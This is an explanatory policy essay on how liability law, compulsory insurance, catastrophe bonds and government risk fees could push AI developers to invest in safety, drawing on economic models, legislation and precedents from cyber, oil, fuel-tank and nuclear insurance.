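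Tsoy models one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each firm, which can add training of its own. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety because a safer model earns a higher fee, but it tends to invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its work.

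An extension makes the provider liable as well. If the law merely moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match. Suppose accidents cost an agency $100,000 a year and the law makes the provider pay half. The agency saves $50,000 in damages and pays $50,000 more for access. Everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same.

The result is different if the law creates new liability. Tsoy separates accident costs that more safety training can reduce from those that no amount of training removes. Safety investment depends on the reducible cost multiplied by a measure of how profitable the market remains. With invented values of 0.02 for the reducible cost and 0.50 for profitability, the product is 0.010. If new liability adds 0.02 to the reducible cost and 0.01 to the unavoidable cost, the product rises to 0.0196 (0.04 × 0.49) and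 investment goes up. If it adds only 0.002 to the reducible cost but 0.10 to the unavoidable cost, the product falls to 0.0088 (0.022 × 0.40) and investment goes down, because companies sell less and so have less reason to invest.

In this model, cheaper safety increases investment only if someone pays for accidents. For the firms' own training, halving the price of safety has the same effect as doubling the reducible accident cost.

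Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes and considers only less serious errors that more training data can reduce. His result about fees also requires customers who would otherwise have paid for the harm. A small travel agency could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, so making the provider liable for one would create a new liability rather than shift the agency's. Many US states let a victim collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible, and the victim would choose the richest. Weil notes that this rule could apply to a whole chain of AI companies.

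Higher fees also don't cancel the incentive to reduce risk when developers compete. If one developer expects to pay $10 billion for accidents and a safer rival expects to pay $2 billion, the less safe developer cannot pass the difference on to customers for long. It has to accept lower profits or reduce its risk.

### The law as it stands

The European Union has moved closest to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software and AI systems as products and covers those that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect where the technology makes one too difficult to prove. The previous directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from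 the same defect, but the new one does not.

The victim must still show that the product was defective, unless the court presumes it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. As safety becomes cheaper and more common, people can expect more of it, so the standard should rise much as it does under negligence. A company can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and this defence might cover some of the most novel AI failures. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless uses of AI.

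California considered protecting developers from lawsuits but decided against it. The state's SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. An early version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under a less protective version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but a victim could have tried to prove otherwise.

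The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, has neither protection. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the statute, which makes an audit under its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The statute does not require developers to have an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable.

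The change matters if the $5 million precaution is too new to appear in the auditors' standard. Under the immunity version, a certified developer could have skipped it without risking liability. Under the law as enacted, a victim can still argue that a reasonable developer would have spent $5 million to avoid $10 million of expected harm.

The main proposal in Congress to extend liability is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced around the start of October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to MeriTalk, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an AI agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Companies and people who operate agents would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly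 caused hacking damage.

"Reasonable safeguards" is the language of negligence, so cheaper safeguards would probably become compulsory while victims bore the harm that remained. Unlike damages, the criminal penalties would threaten executives just as much when the company cannot pay. Murphy said that the heads of AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time".

A House Democrat published draft legislation on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. It would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish certain technical information and do not act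 recklessly. Tsoy's model suggests that moving liability to a doctor would change the system's price more than its safety, as long as the doctor or an insurer could pay the damages.

A third approach could raise or lower developers' liability. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof of compliance and send in auditors. But the measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Weil warns that courts sometimes read a new regulatory scheme as replacing ordinary lawsuits, and he recommends a clause stating that it does not. Without that clause, a developer that satisfied the commerce secretary might not have to compensate its victims.

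President Trump opposed new rules for AI, and Reuters considered the measure unlikely to pass. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that states may act sooner. Most American accident law is state law, so a state could declare advanced AI development abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability on it, unless Congress prevented it.

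## Can insurance raise the developer's share?

A court cannot collect more than a developer has, but an insurer can cover damages beyond that amount. A law requiring developers to buy enough insurance could therefore raise the private share (θ) further than liability alone, but only if careful developers pay less for insurance than careless ones. If they all pay the same, insurance lowers θ instead.

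### How a premium rewards safety

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The law makes it liable for the whole amount and requires it to buy $50 billion of insurance. The fair premium, which equals the insurer's average payout, is $500 million a year.

A safety measure would halve the chance of the accident. If the insurer can check that the developer uses it, the fair premium falls to $250 million a year. The developer therefore buys the measure at $200 million a year but not at $400 million. Both choices are right for society too, because the measure prevents $250 million of expected harm a year. If research lowers the price from $400 million to $200 million, the developer adopts the measure and is $50 million a year better off.

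Now suppose the insurer cannot tell whether the developer uses the measure. It charges $500 million either way, so the developer will not pay for the measure, however cheap it becomes. An insurer that trusted the developer and charged only $250 million would lose $250 million in an average year. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because somebody else will pay for the loss.

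The table shows what the measure saves two developers each year. Dividing each figure by $250 million gives θ.

| Developer's worth | No insurance | Premium reflects safety | Premium ignores safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $250 million | 0 |
| $50 billion or more | $250 million | $250 million | 0 |

Compulsory cover can raise the smaller developer's θ from 0.1 to 1. The larger developer could already pay for the harm, so insurance can only leave its θ at 1 or reduce it. If the insurer sees enough to offer half the right discount, θ is 0.5 for both, up from 0.1 for the smaller developer and down from 1 for the larger one.

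The table assumes that everyone agrees on the risk. A large developer that put the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent would value the measure at only $25 million without insurance, but at $250 million if an insurer charged it for a 1 percent chance. Trout expects this kind of overconfidence to be common, because the developer that builds the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. He would bar developers from using *captives*, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would probably underestimate the risk too.

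Insurance can raise the developer's share only if the developer is liable in the first place. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, makes this objection to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. Without liability, the insurer has no claims to pay and so no reason to care how safe its client is.

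### The conditions for safer conduct

In his 2025 paper on frontier AI, Trout compares the care that insurance discourages with the care that insurers can bring about. He expects insurers to do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people other than the company's customers. Those people cannot punish an unsafe company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can, so insurers have more carelessness to correct.

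Trout's preferred law would cover only a few leading developers and a short list of catastrophes, which insurers could not exclude. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. Large policies matter because inspections cost money. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

He would also like a single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its policyholders). When insurers compete, one that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a cheaper rival. A single insurer keeps the benefit of that work, and a mutual can borrow engineers from its members. Car insurers avoided this problem by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes.

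An insurer's willingness to fund cheaper safety also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry would want every developer to meet accepted practice, but might oppose research that raised the standard, so it would be a poor source of funding. Under strict liability, it would gain from any method that prevents accidents.

Trout contrasts this with a law that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude some risks. He expects that insurers would then compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims, and that the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

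Insurers are unlikely to offer the better version voluntarily. After talking with insurers, Trout thinks a few would sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail well past $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers don't.

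Cover of $2 billion is too small for a fair premium to change a developer's behaviour much. In the illustration, halving a 1 percent risk would cut the premium by $10 million. The $5 billion developer would then pay up to $35 million for the measure instead of $25 million, but the measure costs $200 million. Most of the benefit Trout expects would have to come from inspections, conditions of cover and shared research.

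### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but did little to improve security, and that the same would probably happen with AI insurance.

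Most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, not by its security. They rely on long questionnaires because thorough technical checks are expensive, and a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. An insurer that priced AI risk this way would be the one in the $50 billion illustration that charges $500 million whatever the developer does.

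Insurers also had poor data. Many victims never reported attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a weak guide to the next year's. Some insurers avoided collecting details of an incident because people suing the client might obtain them. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and premiums rose sharply.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. There is little record of harm, the technology changes quickly, and even developers disagree about how to make it safe. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead a large share of an insurer's clients to file claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff favour rules requiring developers to report harms and test their systems.

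The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz had already made a more general case against relying on insurers in 2022. As Trout recounts, they argue that an insurer's competitors can benefit from its safety work. They also point out that a *deductible*, the part of a loss that the client pays itself, is not insurance. If the larger developer in the table had to pay the first $10 billion of a loss, the measure would save it $50 million even if the insurer could not tell whether the developer had adopted it, but only because that $10 billion was uninsured.

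Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused more than $3 billion of insured losses, claims came to 32 percent of premiums, below the usual target of 40 to 60 percent. Claims surged in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, but later returned to their earlier level. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation if the ransomware surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say. Trout also concedes that overall profits do not show whether safer clients paid less, which is the sceptics' main complaint.

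His better reply is that even crude prices can limit how much a company does. If the premium rises with revenue, a developer that releases a system less widely pays less. Such insurance could discourage some reckless expansion, but it would give a developer no discount for adopting a cheaper safety method.

Insurers can also refuse cover to companies that lack a particular precaution. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard across industry. Schwarcz and Wolff note that a company can adopt it but overlook some old accounts. Conditions like this probably work best for simple precautions that an outsider can verify. For AI, they might work for storing a model securely, but not for ensuring that it has safe goals.

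### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

In 2001, Texas adopted a rule that made oil and gas producers carry insurance or a bond against environmental costs they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Premiums depended partly on a producer's safety record. The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its licence, and the order of renewals was close to random. This helped Boomhower separate the rule's effects from other changes in the industry in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019).

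Small producers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large ones did not change meaningfully, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This matches the table above, where compulsory insurance gives a new incentive only to a company that could not have paid for its own accidents.

But some of the improvement came from firms leaving the market. An earlier version of Boomhower's study estimated that the rule immediately pushed out about 6 percent of producers. These producers were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Many of the small firms that stayed cut production, and most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better records.

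Violations can fall considerably just because some firms leave. Suppose that 94 of 100 small firms each commit one violation a year and the other six commit five each, for a total of 124. If those six leave, violations fall by 24 percent even though no remaining firm has become more careful. The American Economic Association attributes the drop in Texas partly to better practices and partly to such departures, but does not say how much each contributed.

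Texas benefited from losing weak firms because safer ones replaced them. Losing weak AI developers might also help, since in Gan's model a race between two labs is less dangerous than a race between three. But the developers that cannot afford insurance are unlikely to be the most dangerous ones, because the leading developers build the most capable systems and could easily pay the premiums. For harms they could pay for themselves, the leading developers resemble the large producers, whose conduct did not change.

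The evidence on underground fuel tanks is more informative about pricing. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state programme, as the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* explains. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied 14 years of records on individual sites. When one state ended its programme and owners had to buy private insurance, the number of leaks fell by more than 20 percent. The researchers estimate that this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoided more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

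Private insurers achieved this by giving owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. Replacing a tank makes the owner's business safer, but an owner who closes one may be leaving the business. The comparison is also with a public scheme, so it shows the value of pricing insurance by risk, not the value of having insurance at all.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why insurance could work better than fines and safety rules. Small firms escaped fines by going bankrupt, and they ignored safety rules because regulators could not monitor every firm. An insurer collects its premium before any accident, and where insurance is compulsory, a firm cannot operate without it.

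The tank studies are good evidence that insurers can reward precautions they can see, but weak evidence that they could do so for an AI system that has never had a serious accident. Trout cites the studies as evidence that insurers reduce catastrophic risks, but the savings were only about $130,000 per leak, and his threshold for a catastrophe is $100 million. Leaks were also common enough for insurers to learn from.

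Companies may also find ways around an insurance requirement. Large oil and gas companies in four states passed low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones, and these transfers were associated with greater environmental risks, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026). An AI company could similarly move a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. Governments also often require too little money. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that the bonds required in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well.

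### The nuclear precedent

Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, directed claims to the plant's operator, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. In exchange, insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the resulting limit on an operator's liability as the maximum insurance available to the industry.

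The pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and adds a surcharge to the premium after a poor result. Trout reports that these surcharges broadly match the federal regulator's findings. He also cites a 1981 study, which found that the insurers' premiums implied serious reactor damage once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, though this could be partly luck, since insurers may have padded their premiums for uncertainty.

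Sceptics can point out that Three Mile Island was insured when its reactor melted down. Trout accepts this and thinks it favours mutual insurers. Nuclear operators formed a mutual after the accident. It insures only companies that belong to INPO, the industry's inspection body, and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. A 1975 law had already made the operators share the cost of a major accident, but they began policing one another only after one had happened and they had started paying premiums in advance.

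Members of a mutual share an interest in their reputation as well as in safety. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and they did. Members of an AI mutual might likewise prefer to keep a frightening finding private.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies the nuclear liability system to AI. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit and without proof of fault, for defined events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The limit makes insurance possible, and sole liability keeps insurers from covering the same disaster several times through different companies.

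Trout argues that the liability limit need not weaken safety if it is well above what developers could pay. He also suggests that a limit much higher than, say, $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care. These conditions now conflict because Anthropic is worth $1.3 trillion. If a disaster killed a million people, a $200 billion limit would cut the most that Anthropic's owners could lose to liability from a tenth of the harm to about 1.5 percent. A limit above $1.3 trillion would avoid this, but it would far exceed the $20 billion that Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover.

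Victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the limit. They also bear the losses from an accident that doesn't meet the definition, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what would count as an AI incident. The Paris Convention, an international nuclear liability treaty, requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states, according to the same paper. Together, these amounts would have covered less than 1 percent of the cost of Fukushima.

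### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds under which each developer would pay investors an estimated 10 to 14 percent a year on the money the investors put at risk. The estimate assumes an expected loss of 2 percent and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty. Part of the payment would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of the developer's safety practices.

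The extra payment for uncertainty could strengthen the incentive. A $100 million bond priced at the low end costs $10 million a year. If the developer halves the expected loss and the index reflects this, the price falls to $5 million, which saves the developer five times the $1 million fall in expected payouts. But $5 million is a small saving for a company that, according to AI Frontiers, may already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. If the index does not reflect the improvement, the developer saves nothing, just as with an insurer that cannot observe its client.

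The bond also needs a rule for when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court award would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker, but the payout might not match the harm. The bond could instead pay out when total AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. That would avoid disputes over who was responsible, though AI Frontiers acknowledges that each developer would then bear less of the cost of its own carelessness. In Tan's race, a cost that every developer shares equally does not delay deployment.

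AI Frontiers hopes the market for these bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover about 0.04 percent of the harm from a million deaths. The bonds would not cover the rest, or any disaster that did not meet their definition. Investors may also demand higher returns because an AI disaster would hurt their technology shares too. AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds failed to sell, it would show that the risk was higher than developers had assumed, but investors might just distrust the index.

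### The government as insurer of last resort

Governments sometimes help insure risks that private insurers will not cover alone. Insurers used to include terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks of September 2001, affordable cover became hard to find, and the US government began to provide *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. That made cover available again, and businesses still bought it from private insurers.

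Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a more direct scheme that would require any developer training a model above a certain size to pay the government a fee for the risk. If experts thought a training run had a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a million deaths, or $13 trillion of harm, the fair fee would be $13 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $6.5 billion, which equals the expected harm prevented. θ could therefore reach 1 even for a disaster that no private insurer could cover.

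The outcome depends on how the government sets the fee. Under the nuclear scheme, the fee was a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could pay less only by building a smaller plant. Trout would instead base the fee on regular surveys of experts, including the developers. The surveys would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks people for their own estimate and for a prediction of what others will say. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do so.

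Developers would still have reasons to lie, since each would want a lower fee for itself and higher fees for its rivals. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, fining collusion, and ensuring that most respondents are independent. But his sample question covers only the danger from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended on that answer alone, a developer that bought better monitoring would pay the same as one that did not. The survey would have to cover each developer's safety measures before the fee could reward them.

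In Tan's model, a fee charged for training an AI system would not delay deployment in a race, because a developer that has already paid it cannot recover the money by waiting. The fee could only discourage developers from training the system in the first place. Charging it at deployment instead would give them a reason to wait.

Expert disagreement could make the fee for the worst disasters almost arbitrary, just as it could make punitive damages arbitrary. If the experts raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction from one in a million to one in 100,000, the fee would rise from $104 billion to about $1 trillion, or four fifths of Anthropic's market value.

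Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate anyone after extinction, but a fee collected beforehand would still give developers a reason to prevent it. The fee would not apply to dangerous models below the size threshold, and developers in other countries could avoid it unless their own governments charged a similar one.
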